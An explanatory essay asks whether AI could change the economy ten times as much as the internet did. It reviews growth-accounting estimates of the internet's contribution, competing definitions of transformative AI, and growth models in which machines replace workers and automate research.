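# Could AI change the economy ten times as much as the internet did? Size, timing, and preparation for jobs, inequality and catastrophic risk

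## What is being claimed when AI is compared with the internet?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing a program, reading an X-ray or drafting a contract. Economists broadly expect it to raise output and change jobs, but they disagree about how much and how soon. The internet is a convenient comparison because it is recent, it reached almost every industry, and many workers remember the economy before it.

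Charles I. Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, ends his talks on AI by comparing it with the internet. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) asks how much the internet changed the world between 1990 and 2020, and whether AI will change it more or less between 2015 and 2045. His answer is "much more". Five months earlier, at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) had said "probably even more" in *AI and Economic Growth*, so he has become more confident. The 30-year periods are part of his point, because a change that takes 30 years instead of five can still be very large. He wants governments and companies to use that time to prepare. In May 2026 he added a warning to the same slides that the harms could come sooner than the benefits.

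Jones puts no figure on "much more". Ten times, or one order of magnitude, is a stricter claim and has the advantage that it can be tested against data.

AI can do much more now than it could in 2023. Jones used to open ChatGPT about once a month, and the best thing he got from it was a birthday card for his mother-in-law. Then he gave OpenAI's o1 Pro model a mathematical problem that had taken him a couple of hours that morning, and in five minutes it produced five pages of correct equations. That model is now outdated, and as of December 2026 the strongest systems work as agents, which plan and carry out long jobs with little supervision. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. In February 2026, Jones was still asking in his slides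 whether agents might automate most coding "in the next decade".

### Output, productivity and growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year, here always adjusted for inflation. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If an economy consists of one bakery, whose staff work 400 hours a week and bake 4,000 loaves, its labour productivity is ten loaves an hour. If the owner buys another oven and the same hours yield 4,400 loaves, labour productivity rises by 10%, but some of that gain comes from the extra equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It would rise by the full 10% only if the same staff hours and ovens produced the extra bread, for example through a better baking schedule. That is why *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report on the social effects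 of AI, links TFP growth to innovation.

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers. If the bakery earns $10,000 a week after paying for flour and power, and $6,000 of it goes on wages, the labour share is 60% and the capital share, which goes to the owner, is 40%. The labour share in the United States today is also about 60%, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

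When growth rises from 2% to 3% a year, it rises by one percentage point, but the economy grows 50% faster. Confusing the level of output with its growth rate is a more serious mistake. An economy that produces 100 today and grows by 2% a year will produce 181 after 30 years. An invention that raises every firm's productivity once, by 10%, would lift this to 199, and output would stay 10% higher than without the invention. An invention that raises growth to 3% a year would lift it to 243. Output would then be 34% higher than without the invention, and after 60 years it would be 80% higher.

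For a while the two cases look the same. If the one-off gain of 10% takes a decade to spread from firm to firm, growth runs at about 3% during that decade and then drops back to 2%. Some innovations behave this way, and their boost to growth fades once the market is saturated. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, contrast them with two kinds of invention whose effects last much longer. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the internet, spreads widely and keeps improving, which prompts new rounds of invention. An "invention in the method of invention", such as the microscope, makes research itself more productive. How long AI's boost to growth lasts depends largely on whether AI turns out to be either of these, or both.

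Economists also have to choose a baseline for measuring AI's effect. In a working paper from the research institute of the AI developer Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues compare each of their scenarios with the path the US economy would take without AI. By 2030, GDP is 1.6% above that path in their modest scenario, 8.3% above it in the substantial one and 32% above it in the extreme one. Growth rates differ even more than these GDP levels. AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth in the modest scenario, while in the extreme one the economy is growing by 15% a year by 2030. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

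### Two scenarios and a straight line

In the more dramatic of Jones's two scenarios, AI sharply accelerates growth. AI agents take over most programming, including the programming used to improve AI. Companies can then run billions of virtual research assistants, each far faster than a person, to work on chips, medicines and robots. Better robots then take over physical work. Jones concedes that any of these steps could fail, but he does not see one that is certain to fail.

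His other scenario, business as usual, is based on the long-run growth record of the United States, where average income per person has grown at a nearly constant rate of about 2% a year for 150 years. Growth at that pace doubles income every 35 years and multiplies it almost twentyfold over 150. Conversable Economist (2026), the blog of the economics editor Timothy Taylor, quotes Jones's published article as noting that Thomas Edison's experiments with electric lighting were just beginning in the 1870s. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet all came later, and none of them changed the long-run growth rate.

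The line shows only what happened, and nobody can observe how the country would have grown without electricity or the internet, so it doesn't establish that AI will leave growth unchanged. Jones's explanation is that new ideas keep getting harder to find. If so, growth would have slowed without a supply of great inventions, and each one helped to hold it at 2%. AI might also only keep growth at that rate.

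This pessimistic reading leaves room for a large effect. Suppose that growth would sink to 1% a year without AI, and that AI keeps it at 2%. The graph would still show a straight line, yet AI would be adding one percentage point a year, four times the internet's estimated contribution of about 0.25 points to US productivity growth in the late 1990s. The straight line is therefore good evidence that a great invention need not speed up growth, but it is poor evidence of how much any one invention contributed. It also covers only one country, which was at or near the technological frontier for most of the period.

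Jones has worked with this graph since his doctoral dissertation and admits that it biases him towards pessimism. He still expects AI to change things profoundly over 25 years. He is more guarded in the abstract of his working paper, where he calls faster growth "distinctly possible" but expects "weak links" (essential tasks that machines cannot yet do) to delay it.

### What counts as transformative AI

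Much of the research on these questions concerns "transformative AI", a term that authors use quite differently. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* stresses that this is a much larger change than people usually have in mind when they call a technology transformative. In the essay series *Digitalist Papers*, the editors also use the Industrial Revolution as their standard but, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports, add that the change must come much faster and that the systems must surpass the most capable people in several fields.

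Other definitions set numerical thresholds. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal), as summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), calls AI transformative if growth in total factor productivity reaches at least three to five times its historical average. An earlier draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024), lists several rival tests. One is output growth of 30% a year, about ten times the average since industrialisation. Another is AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. The draft calls this test flawed because machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks that people did in 1800, and people moved on to other tasks.

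*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI even more strictly, as unaided machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. Full adoption of such machines would automate all human labour.

The choice among these definitions can decide the comparison in advance. If AI is defined as technology that rivals the Industrial Revolution, it will matter more than the internet did, and the only open question is whether anyone will build it. A definition based on ability leaves a little more open, because firms still have to put the machines to work. But if machines do every job better than people, a very large rise in output is nearly assumed. Studies that start from such AI call for the same caution. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a September 2025 conference whose organisers asked economists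 to "suspend disbelief" and reason from the premise that the technology exists. The resulting papers are useful for working out the consequences of such AI, but they are not evidence that it will exist.

The numerical thresholds are also far apart. If TFP normally grows by 1% a year, to take a round figure, then Brynjolfsson and colleagues' test for transformative AI, growth three to five times as fast, requires an extra two to four percentage points. Ten times the internet's contribution would be an extra 2.5 points. That would meet the test but still leave the economy about 25 points short of growing by 30% a year. A fair comparison has to consider AI as companies build it and people use it, with whatever abilities it has by 2045.

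### Four meanings of "ten times"

The most literal version of the claim is about annual growth. An extra 2.5 percentage points would raise US growth from about 2% to 4.5% a year. If that lasted for 30 years, output would be slightly more than double what it would otherwise have been.

Ten times the internet's cumulative gain in output is an easier test for AI to pass. Suppose the internet added its 0.25 percentage points a year to growth for only five years. Output would then be about 1.2% higher than without it. AI could produce ten times that gain, about 12%, by adding just 0.4 points a year for 30 years, though no single year would look remarkable. Someone who predicts "ten times the internet" should therefore say whether they mean a doubling of output or a gain of about 12%.

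More than a third of Jones's window for AI has already passed. If AI had added nothing by 2026, the economy would have to grow almost 6% a year from then until 2045 for output to be twice what it would have been without AI.

A third possibility is that AI benefits people in ways GDP misses. Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Coyle and Poquiz on two such gaps, free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. Korinek and colleagues leave home use of AI out of their model and note that it lies largely outside GDP. Jones shows how much such omissions can matter by comparing France with the United States. French GDP per person is about two thirds of the American figure, but the French work less, live about two and a half years longer and have less inequality. Each of these adds roughly ten percentage points to France's score on his broader measure of welfare, bringing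 it to about 95% of the US level. Across countries, GDP per person and this welfare measure have a correlation of 0.95, so GDP remains a good first guide.

GDP leaves out some of the internet's benefits, such as free search, maps and video calls, just as it leaves out some of AI's. A broader measure would therefore enlarge both effects, and the ratio between them could move in either direction. Counting health might raise AI's effect more than the internet's, though large health gains from AI are only a distant possibility. Jones argues that people who are already well off gain less from further consumption than from longer life, and Taylor suggests that extra decades of healthy life could matter more than any effect on growth.

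Finally, "ten times" may refer to broad social change, which has no unit of measurement. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) look for changes that are "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo them even with the necessary knowledge and resources. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would probably kill a catastrophic number of people. They list the computer and the internet together as the latest of five technological transformations since 1770. They place the Industrial Revolution as a whole in a higher class because it changed the course of economic growth and human well-being more than any single technology has. On this scale, the closest equivalent to "ten times the internet" would be a transformation in that higher class.

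Social change of this kind can also come without much economic growth. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy, although few people would call them a general-purpose technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that mass surveillance could similarly change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent, permanently and regardless of its effect on GDP.

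## How much did the internet add to the economy?

Testing a tenfold claim requires a figure for the internet, and economists never agreed on one. The internet baseline of 0.25 percentage points a year comes from a single study of US industries in the late 1990s. Some researchers studying the same boom credited the internet itself with almost nothing, while others credited information technology (IT) as a whole with nearly three times the baseline. The estimates differ largely because the researchers measured different things.

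### How growth accounting works

Most estimates of what a technology adds to growth rely on growth accounting, a method that the economist Robert Solow pioneered in 1957. It separates the output growth that comes from using more labour and equipment from a remainder, which is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP):

output growth = sum of (income share of each input × growth of that input) + TFP growth

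In the bakery example, 60% of income goes to wages and 40% to the owner of the ovens. If staff hours grow by 1% and the stock of ovens by 5%, the extra inputs should raise output by 0.6 × 1% plus 0.4 × 5%, which is 2.6%. If the bakery bakes 3% more bread, the remaining 0.4% is TFP growth.

Two Federal Reserve economists, Oliner and Sichel (2000), applied this method to US businesses outside farming in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*. They split equipment into computers, software, communications equipment and everything else. Firms don't record how much income their computers earn, so Oliner and Sichel inferred it from what a computer costs to own. In 1997, capital of all kinds earned a net return of about 4% a year. Personal computers also lost about 30% a year to depreciation, and their prices were falling by another 34%. A firm with $1,000 worth of them therefore had to earn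 about $680 a year from them to do as well as it would have by buying something else.

By this estimate, computers accounted for only 1.4% of business income in the early 1990s. Their stock grew by about 17% a year, so they added 17% × 1.4%, or about a quarter of a percentage point, to annual output growth. In 1996–99 the stock grew by 36% a year and the income share was 1.8%, which raised the contribution to about 0.6 points. To explain labour productivity instead of output, Oliner and Sichel subtracted the growth of hours worked from both sides of the equation, so equipment adds to productivity growth only to the extent that its stock grows faster than hours.

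Growth accounting assumes that firms earn a normal return on whatever they buy. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (Stiroh 2001) gives the extreme example of companies that invest heavily in equipment and never use it. Growth accounting would still attribute some growth to the equipment, and measured TFP growth would be lower to compensate. Growth accounting alone therefore cannot prove that computers were worth buying.

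### The internet and the rest of information technology

US labour productivity grew by 1.6% a year in 1991–95 and by almost 2.7% a year in 1996–99, an acceleration of 1.05 percentage points. Oliner and Sichel attribute about two thirds of this, or 0.72 points, to IT: 0.46 points to its growing use and 0.26 points to greater efficiency in making computers and the chips inside them. The San Francisco Fed's *Sources of Increased Labor Productivity Growth, 1996–1999 versus 1991–1995* uses the same research but counts all chip production as IT, and puts IT's contribution higher, at 0.82 points out of 1.04.

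These figures cover only the change since the early 1990s, when IT was already contributing to growth. Its whole contribution in 1996–99 was about 1.4 points a year, or roughly half of all productivity growth. Other economists' estimates are smaller. An estimate in the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) puts the contribution of computers, software and communications equipment to output growth at 0.76 points a year in 1995–98, while Oliner and Sichel's figure for 1996–99 is 1.08.

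Oliner and Sichel made only a rough calculation for the internet itself. They took a generous estimate of online sales in 1999, $135 billion, most of it trade between businesses. Books and CDs cost 9–16% less online than in shops, so they assumed that selling online saved 10% of the resources. That came to $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output. Spread over four years, it is considerably less than 0.1 percentage points a year. This is a poor estimate of the internet's whole effect because it covers only savings from buying and selling online. It leaves out email, shared databases and firms' other uses of networks, and the equipment that the internet led firms to buy is already counted in the IT total.

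Goss (2001), in *The Internet's contribution to US productivity growth*, instead used a production function, an equation that relates an industry's output to its inputs, to estimate the effect of internet use at work across US industries from 1997 to 1999. Internet use added roughly 0.25 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The gain was 0.52 points in industries that otherwise used little IT and less than 0.04 points in those that used a lot. This is the most direct measurement of the three, but it covers only three years of a boom. It could also be too high if the industries that went online fastest were already becoming more productive for other reasons.

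A third figure, Robert Litan and Alice Rivlin's 0.2–0.4 points, was a projection (*Projecting the economic impact of the Internet*, Litan and Rivlin, 2001), although people often cite it as an estimate for the late 1990s. In *The Economy and the Internet* (Rivlin and Litan, 2001), the same range applies to manufacturing alone. Andrew McAfee of Harvard Business School started from the network-equipment maker Cisco, which put its own savings from the internet at more than 5% of costs. He assumed that other manufacturers would save 1–2% over five years, or 0.2–0.4% a year.

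Litan and Rivlin's *Beyond the Dot.coms* (Brookings, 2001) projected that the internet would add 0.25–0.5 percentage points a year to economy-wide growth over the following five years. They had asked specialists in each sector to study the companies that made most use of the internet and estimate what would happen as others copied them. They called the results "educated guesses". Most of the expected savings were in routine paperwork. For instance, processing a health-insurance claim on paper cost $10–15, and web-based firms hoped to do it for 2–4 cents. Rivlin explained in *The “New Economy”* that many of these savings were one-off. The projection turned them into a growth rate by spreading them over the five years.

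Robert Gordon of Northwestern University doubted that computers had done much for the businesses that used them. Outside the manufacture of durable goods, which includes computers, productivity growth had risen by 0.86 percentage points. Gordon attributed 0.63 points of this rise to the business cycle and only 0.04 to a better underlying trend. Stiroh tested this view by comparing 61 industries, reasoning that a gain from the business cycle should not depend on how much IT an industry used. Productivity growth accelerated by about one percentage point more in the industries that used IT heavily. The 26 industries that used IT most intensively contributed 0.66 points to the national acceleration, the two that produced IT contributed 0.16, and the other 33 together contributed 0.08.

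Stiroh's finding is good evidence that IT mattered to its users, and it doesn't assume that every purchase pays off. But it doesn't separate the internet from other IT, and it seems to conflict with Goss's finding that the internet helped light users of IT most. Both can be true, since Stiroh measured all IT equipment and Goss measured only internet use. Still, 0.25 points is best read as a rough middle figure, between Oliner and Sichel's near-zero estimate and 0.5, the top of the Brookings projection.

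### The boom fades

Fast productivity growth outlasted the dot-com crash and the 2001 recession, which counts against a purely cyclical explanation. It doesn't clearly favour IT either. *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) found that IT's contribution fell after 2000 while productivity growth rose further. Part of the later gain probably came from cost-cutting, because the industries whose profits had dropped most tended to have the largest productivity gains. Firms may also have still been learning to use the IT they had bought in the 1990s.

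After the boom, US business productivity growth fell from 3.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2004–15, according to *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (Murray, 2018). In Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, the contribution of computer and electronics makers to TFP growth fell from 0.45 percentage points a year in 1997–2005 to 0.10 in 2005–18. Over the same periods, the contributions of retailers and wholesalers fell from 0.22 and 0.18 points to slightly below zero.

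The internet clearly reorganised retail and wholesale, and online shopping kept growing after 2005. But the level of productivity in these industries seems to have risen only once, over about a decade, so it is doubtful that the internet kept adding 0.25 points a year up to 2020.

The economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet's economic impact would be no greater than the fax machine's. He has since admitted he was wrong that the internet would peter out. But when he compared growth in labour productivity and total factor productivity over successive 25-year periods, he found no great boom after the internet arrived. He points out that most of what people consume is still physical goods and services delivered in person.

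### Benefits that GDP leaves out

Krugman's figures do not fully measure how much better off the internet made people, because GDP largely misses free services and many gains in convenience and accuracy. Brookings gives the example of better medical records, which could save lives without adding anything to measured output.

When a service is free, economists can estimate its value by asking people how much money they would accept to go without it for a month. In stricter versions of this experiment, researchers pay some participants and check that they stay off the service. If half the users of an online map would give it up for $20 or less and the other half would want more, the median user values it at $20 a month.

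Such answers are not comparable with GDP because they capture the whole benefit of a service, whereas GDP values goods at their market price. A household pays little for tap water and would demand far more to live without it, but GDP includes only what the household pays. Counting the full benefit for internet services alone would make the internet look larger than older technologies only because it was measured differently.

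Free digital services make people better off in ways that output statistics miss, but Byrne (2016) concluded that the estimated gains are too small to make up for slower productivity growth in the market economy after 2004. By 2018, the slowdown had cost about $95,000 in lost output per worker, or some $7,000 for each year since 2005.

Krugman adds that official figures have always missed some improvements in people's lives. They did not directly capture the fall in infant mortality that came with better sanitation, or the cleaner air after 1970. Only about one US household in five had a washing machine around 1920, and by 1970 almost every household had or could use one. He doubts that broadband made more difference than these changes did. There is no common measure for all these gains, so the comparison remains a matter of judgement, but it puts the burden of proof on those who say the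 internet's hidden benefits were exceptional.

The internet also moved money between people without creating more of it. When online price comparison forces a shop to cut its profit margin, its customers gain what its owner loses. Rivlin and Litan point out that this doesn't raise productivity unless costs fall too.

### Jobs and pay

Small effects on total output can coincide with drastic effects on particular jobs. *How the Internet Rewired Work* (Sigelman, 2025) describes how travel agents declined as booking moved online, and meter readers as utilities went digital. The number of telemarketers fell by 75%. Counter clerk jobs lasted longer, but their number fell by 30% between 2015 and 2023 as kiosks and then apps took over the work.

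Sigelman argues that these jobs were easy to replace because they consisted mostly of one routine task. An accountant's job was harder to replace because it combined bookkeeping with tax strategy, audits and client advice, and the internet sped up only parts of it. Only about 10% of US workers, such as butchers and carpet installers, now use the internet very little at work.

New jobs also appeared, often where few people had expected them. The United States now has about 65,000 social-media managers and 200,000 information-security analysts, but warehouses and delivery gained the most jobs, adding hundreds of thousands. Other causes also affected these figures, so they don't measure the internet's net effect on employment. Workers in shrinking occupations could not count on finding similar jobs in growing ones, since a job driving a delivery van takes different skills from selling holidays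 and may be in a different town.

The effect on average pay was probably modest. If employers had passed on the full 0.25 points a year, someone on $50,000 would have earned about $600 a year more after five years. But workers and places that were already doing well were better placed to benefit early. In 2001, people who didn't use the internet were more often old, poor, less educated or from minorities, and Brookings warned that bringing them online might take a generation.

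### What ten times the internet would require

The estimates lead to very different thresholds for AI. The table assumes that the US economy would grow by 2% a year without AI and that AI's contribution is spread evenly over 30 years.

| What is multiplied by ten | Extra growth needed from AI each year | Output after 30 years, compared with the no-AI path |
|---|---|---|
| The internet's total gain, if it added 0.25 points a year for five years (1.2%) | 0.4 points | 12% higher |
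| The internet's total gain, if it added 0.25 points a year for 30 years (about 8%) | about 2 points | about 78% higher |
| The internet's annual addition (0.25 points) | 2.5 points | about twice as high |
| IT's addition to the acceleration of the late 1990s (about 0.7 points) | 7 points | about seven times as high |

The 8% in the second row is 0.25% a year compounded for 30 years (1.0025^30 ≈ 1.078, a gain of 7.8%). The doubling in the third row is more than ten times that gain, which would be 78%. With compounding, an annual contribution ten times as large produces a total gain more than ten times as large.

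The second row is the closest comparison because it gives both technologies 30 years, but it generously assumes that the internet's late-1990s pace lasted until 2020. The third row sets a higher threshold for AI, which would have to have ten times the effect of the internet's best years for three decades. Both rows also apply a productivity figure for businesses to the whole economy, although businesses outside farming produce only about three quarters of US GDP. If governments, charities and households gained less, the internet's effect was smaller and the thresholds should be lower.

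The IT baseline makes sense if the internet cannot be separated from the computers it ran on. It makes the tenfold claim extreme, because the economy would have to grow by about 9% a year for 30 years. If the baseline is IT's whole contribution of 1.4 percentage points, AI would have to add 14 points a year. A forecaster could therefore reject "ten times information technology" and still accept "ten times the internet".

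If AI had added nothing to the economy by 2026, the economy would have to grow about 5% a year until 2045 to reach the 78% threshold. To reach the 12% threshold, it would have to grow only about 0.6 percentage points a year faster than it would without AI.

### An economy without the internet

All these thresholds depend on knowing what would have happened without the internet. Rivlin and Litan conceded that nobody can know how productive firms would have been without it. They added that the internet could add to productivity growth without a visible acceleration, because growth from other sources might be slowing at the same time.

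Oliner and Sichel's figures for an earlier period show how this can happen. Between 1974 and 1990, US productivity grew by only 1.4% a year, and many people concluded that computers were adding nothing. Oliner and Sichel attribute 0.45 percentage points of that annual growth to the use of IT. Without it, productivity would have grown by about 1% a year if everything else had stayed the same.

The internet may similarly have kept growth from falling below 2%. If growth would otherwise have slipped to 1.5%, the internet added 0.5 points a year, twice the baseline, and ten times that would be 5 points. Krugman treats this kind of argument as an excuse for disappointing numbers, and it can be abused, because assuming a large enough slump would make any invention look important. Stiroh's and Goss's comparisons between industries partly avoid this problem because they do not require guessing how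 fast the national economy would have grown without the technology, but they can miss benefits that reached every industry equally.

The same uncertainty applies to AI, and recent data can already support opposite conclusions. US labour productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That matches the average since 1947, which suggests that nothing has changed. But it is also 0.6 points faster than in 2007–19, an increase more than twice the internet baseline. Generative AI came into wide use only in the second half of this period, and nobody knows whether productivity would have kept growing at the slow pace of the 2010s without it.

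## Why might AI's effect be far larger?

The internet gave workers better information and put them in touch with each other, but people still did the work. A lawyer who could find a precedent in minutes instead of hours got through more cases, but the firm still needed the lawyer. If an AI system could handle a whole case, the firm could take on more clients by renting more computing power instead of hiring more lawyers.

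That possibility is the main reason to expect far more from AI than from the internet. An economy can turn part of its output into more ovens, lorries and computers, but not into more workers, who take about 20 years to raise and train. If AI and robots could do people's work, output would depend mainly on how fast firms could build machines. In the podcast interview *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (Clearer Thinking, 2026), the economist Anton Korinek compares this change to the Industrial Revolution, which moved the economy from depending mainly on land to depending mainly on labour.

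In the past, higher output also led to more workers, because more food supported more people, who had more ideas about how to produce food. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use this loop to explain why world growth sped up over the centuries and why it stopped speeding up in the 20th century, as population growth slowed in richer countries. AI would bring the loop back, because firms could spend rising income on more AI workers. Figures for ancient output are unreliable, so history supports this explanation only weakly, but the arithmetic of growth with AI workers doesn't depend on that history.

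### Machines in place of workers

Suppose the owner of the bakery buys a second oven. It raises output only if someone has time to use it, and a tenth oven would mostly stand idle. These diminishing returns are why a country can't keep growing fast just by saving more. If a machine could also do the baker's job, every new oven could come with its own baker, and ten times as many machines would bake ten times as much bread. Output would then be proportional to capital:

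output = a × K

Here K is the value of all the machines, and *a* is the output that a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year. Growth depends on how much of that output the owners reinvest:

growth rate = saving rate × a − depreciation

If machines produce half their own cost each year (*a* = 0.5), owners reinvest 30% of output and 5% of the machines wear out, the economy grows by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 10% a year. Output then doubles about every seven years without any new inventions. If better technology also raised *a* by 2% a year, the stock of machines would grow by about 13% a year after a decade and 17% after two.

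Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, find that machines substituting for workers is the most dependable route to much faster growth. The machines don't have to be perfect substitutes, only close enough that adding more of them can always make up for a shortage of workers, which today's capital can't do. They also don't have to become cheap quickly. If a robot that can do every job stays at the same price while wages keep rising, it will eventually cost less than a worker.

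Erdil and Besiroglu worked out how cheap an AI worker would have to be for explosive growth, which they define as world output rising at least 30% in a year above its previous peak. They assumed that labour, human or artificial, accounts for 70% of production and that technology stands still. The condition is:

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

They estimate that enough hardware to match a human brain's computing power cost about $15,000 in 2023. The economy would then have to save 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done.

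This result is fragile. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, which is within the range of expert estimates, the hardware would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the cost of computing halves about every two and a half years, so the hardware would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years. But the calculation also depends on software that gets as much work out of each operation as a brain does, and it leaves out the price rise that would follow if every company tried to buy chips at once.

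### Machines that do research

In the example above, reinvestment did most of the work. Better technology can do more, and technology comes from research. Economists describe its growth with an idea production function:

growth rate of technology = constant × R^λ ÷ T^β

R is research effort and T is the level of technology. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below one, because ten teams working at once make less than ten times the progress of one team. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

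Ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Technology in the leading economies has improved at a roughly constant rate for more than a century, although the number of researchers has grown greatly. One explanation is that researchers make the easier discoveries first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated that λ/β for the US economy is about one third, which means that in the long run research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to improve technology by 1% a year. As long as people do the research, that requires a growing population or a growing share of people doing it.

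If machines took over all research while people still did everything else, a 1% improvement in technology would raise output by 1%, which would pay for 1% more research machines. With a ratio λ/β of one third, those machines would eventually improve technology by another 0.33%, the next round would add 0.11%, and so on, for a total gain of 1.5%. This loop would make growth 50% faster, but growth would keep accelerating only if λ/β were above one, so that each round added more than the last.

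*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) summarises a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that leads to the same condition. When machines do all the research, the number of new ideas each year is K × T^φ, and growth can explode if φ (phi) is above zero, which means that existing knowledge on balance makes new ideas easier to find. Bloom's estimate corresponds to a φ of about minus two. In the same model, if machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, the growth rate stays constant, as it did through 150 years of engines, electricity and computers. Growth rises only if AI increases that fraction.

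The condition is easier to meet if machines also do part of the production, because extra output then pays for more research and for machines that raise output further. Capital earns about 40% of US income, so in a simple version of the model that leaves out weak links, a 1% gain in technology eventually raises output by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7%. The ratio λ/β then only has to exceed 0.6. If capital's share rose above two thirds, Bloom's estimate of one third would be enough.

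The ratio also differs between fields, and Trammell and Korinek collect several estimates. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the average ability of researchers fell as more people joined the profession, which made ideas look harder to find than they were. An AI company could avoid this problem by copying its best model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

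| Source of the estimate | Ratio λ/β | Would growth accelerate if machines did only the research? (needs more than 1) | And if extra output also paid for machines in production? (needs more than 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy (Bloom and co-authors) | about 0.33 | No | No |
| Whole US economy, allowing for falling researcher ability (Ekerdt and Wu) | about 0.6 | No | Borderline |
| AI software (Forethought) | above 1 | Yes | Yes |
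| Computer chips (Trammell and Korinek, from Bloom's data) | about 5 | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are less conclusive than they look, because they apply to the whole economy only if growth depended on software or chips alone, and because chip designers have probably borrowed a lot from other industries. Better software alone could still produce much more capable AI within months, as Forethought argues, without raising the output of farms or hospitals.

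Other things could slow automated research even where the ratio is favourable. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a million virtual scientists might not be much faster than a thousand. Research may also need data that only real production generates, such as results from patients taking a new drug. And if inventions arrive too quickly, each one becomes obsolete before its owner can profit from it, which weakens the reason to invest.

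Even without an explosion, automation could produce years of unusually fast progress. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. The world has about as many human researchers, and the computing power of these chips has doubled roughly every ten months.

### Adding robots

Korinek roughly estimates in the podcast that only 10–20% of the economy is purely cognitive work. The rest needs at least some physical action, so AI that only thinks would soon be limited by a shortage of workers for physical tasks. Robots could remove this limit, and they could also build chip factories, power stations and more robots, so capital could replace labour throughout the economy.

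Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 estimate for the cost of an AI worker leaves out robots, however. They mention that an industrial spot-welding system cost about $100,000 in 2015. If every AI worker needed a body at that price, their formula would require the economy to save 83% of its output. The required saving would be lower in practice, because office work needs no body, a robot can work nights and weekends, and mass production would cut the price. Still, the case for explosive growth depends at least as much on cheap, capable robots as on software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the feedback loops outside software would take five to 20 years, while the software loop might take only months.

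### What the growth models predict

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combined these mechanisms in *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the world economy. In the model, investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. The resulting computing power determines which tasks AI can do. Automating those tasks raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. The model includes costs for expanding capital too quickly, and users can add a natural resource in fixed supply.

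The model's default settings produce 23% growth in the world economy in 2027, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a critical review. Much of this growth comes from enormous investment. Epoch AI calculated that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 would have been $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centres. The model has a single planner who chooses investment to maximise long-run consumption, and who invests heavily because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. Real investors have to worry about competitors, financing and whether the technology will work. The 23% is therefore a poor guide to 2027, but the simulation shows that fast growth requires giving up a large share of current consumption.

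GATE also leaves out some things that would slow growth, such as shortages of training data and the extra difficulty of physical tasks. But it omits AI's contribution to research outside AI too, which would speed growth up.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study how research in one field helps another. Better software helps engineers design chips, better chips run more software, and higher output pays for more of both. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model heads towards infinity by a particular date. No real economy can do that, so the result is best read as a prediction that growth would accelerate sharply until something outside the model stopped it. Weak links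 don't prevent this acceleration in their model if automation spreads fast enough.

Erdil and Besiroglu are more cautious about the overall odds. After reviewing nine objections, they consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. It is far from certain that AI will be able to do so, and the estimate is their own judgement, not the output of a model.

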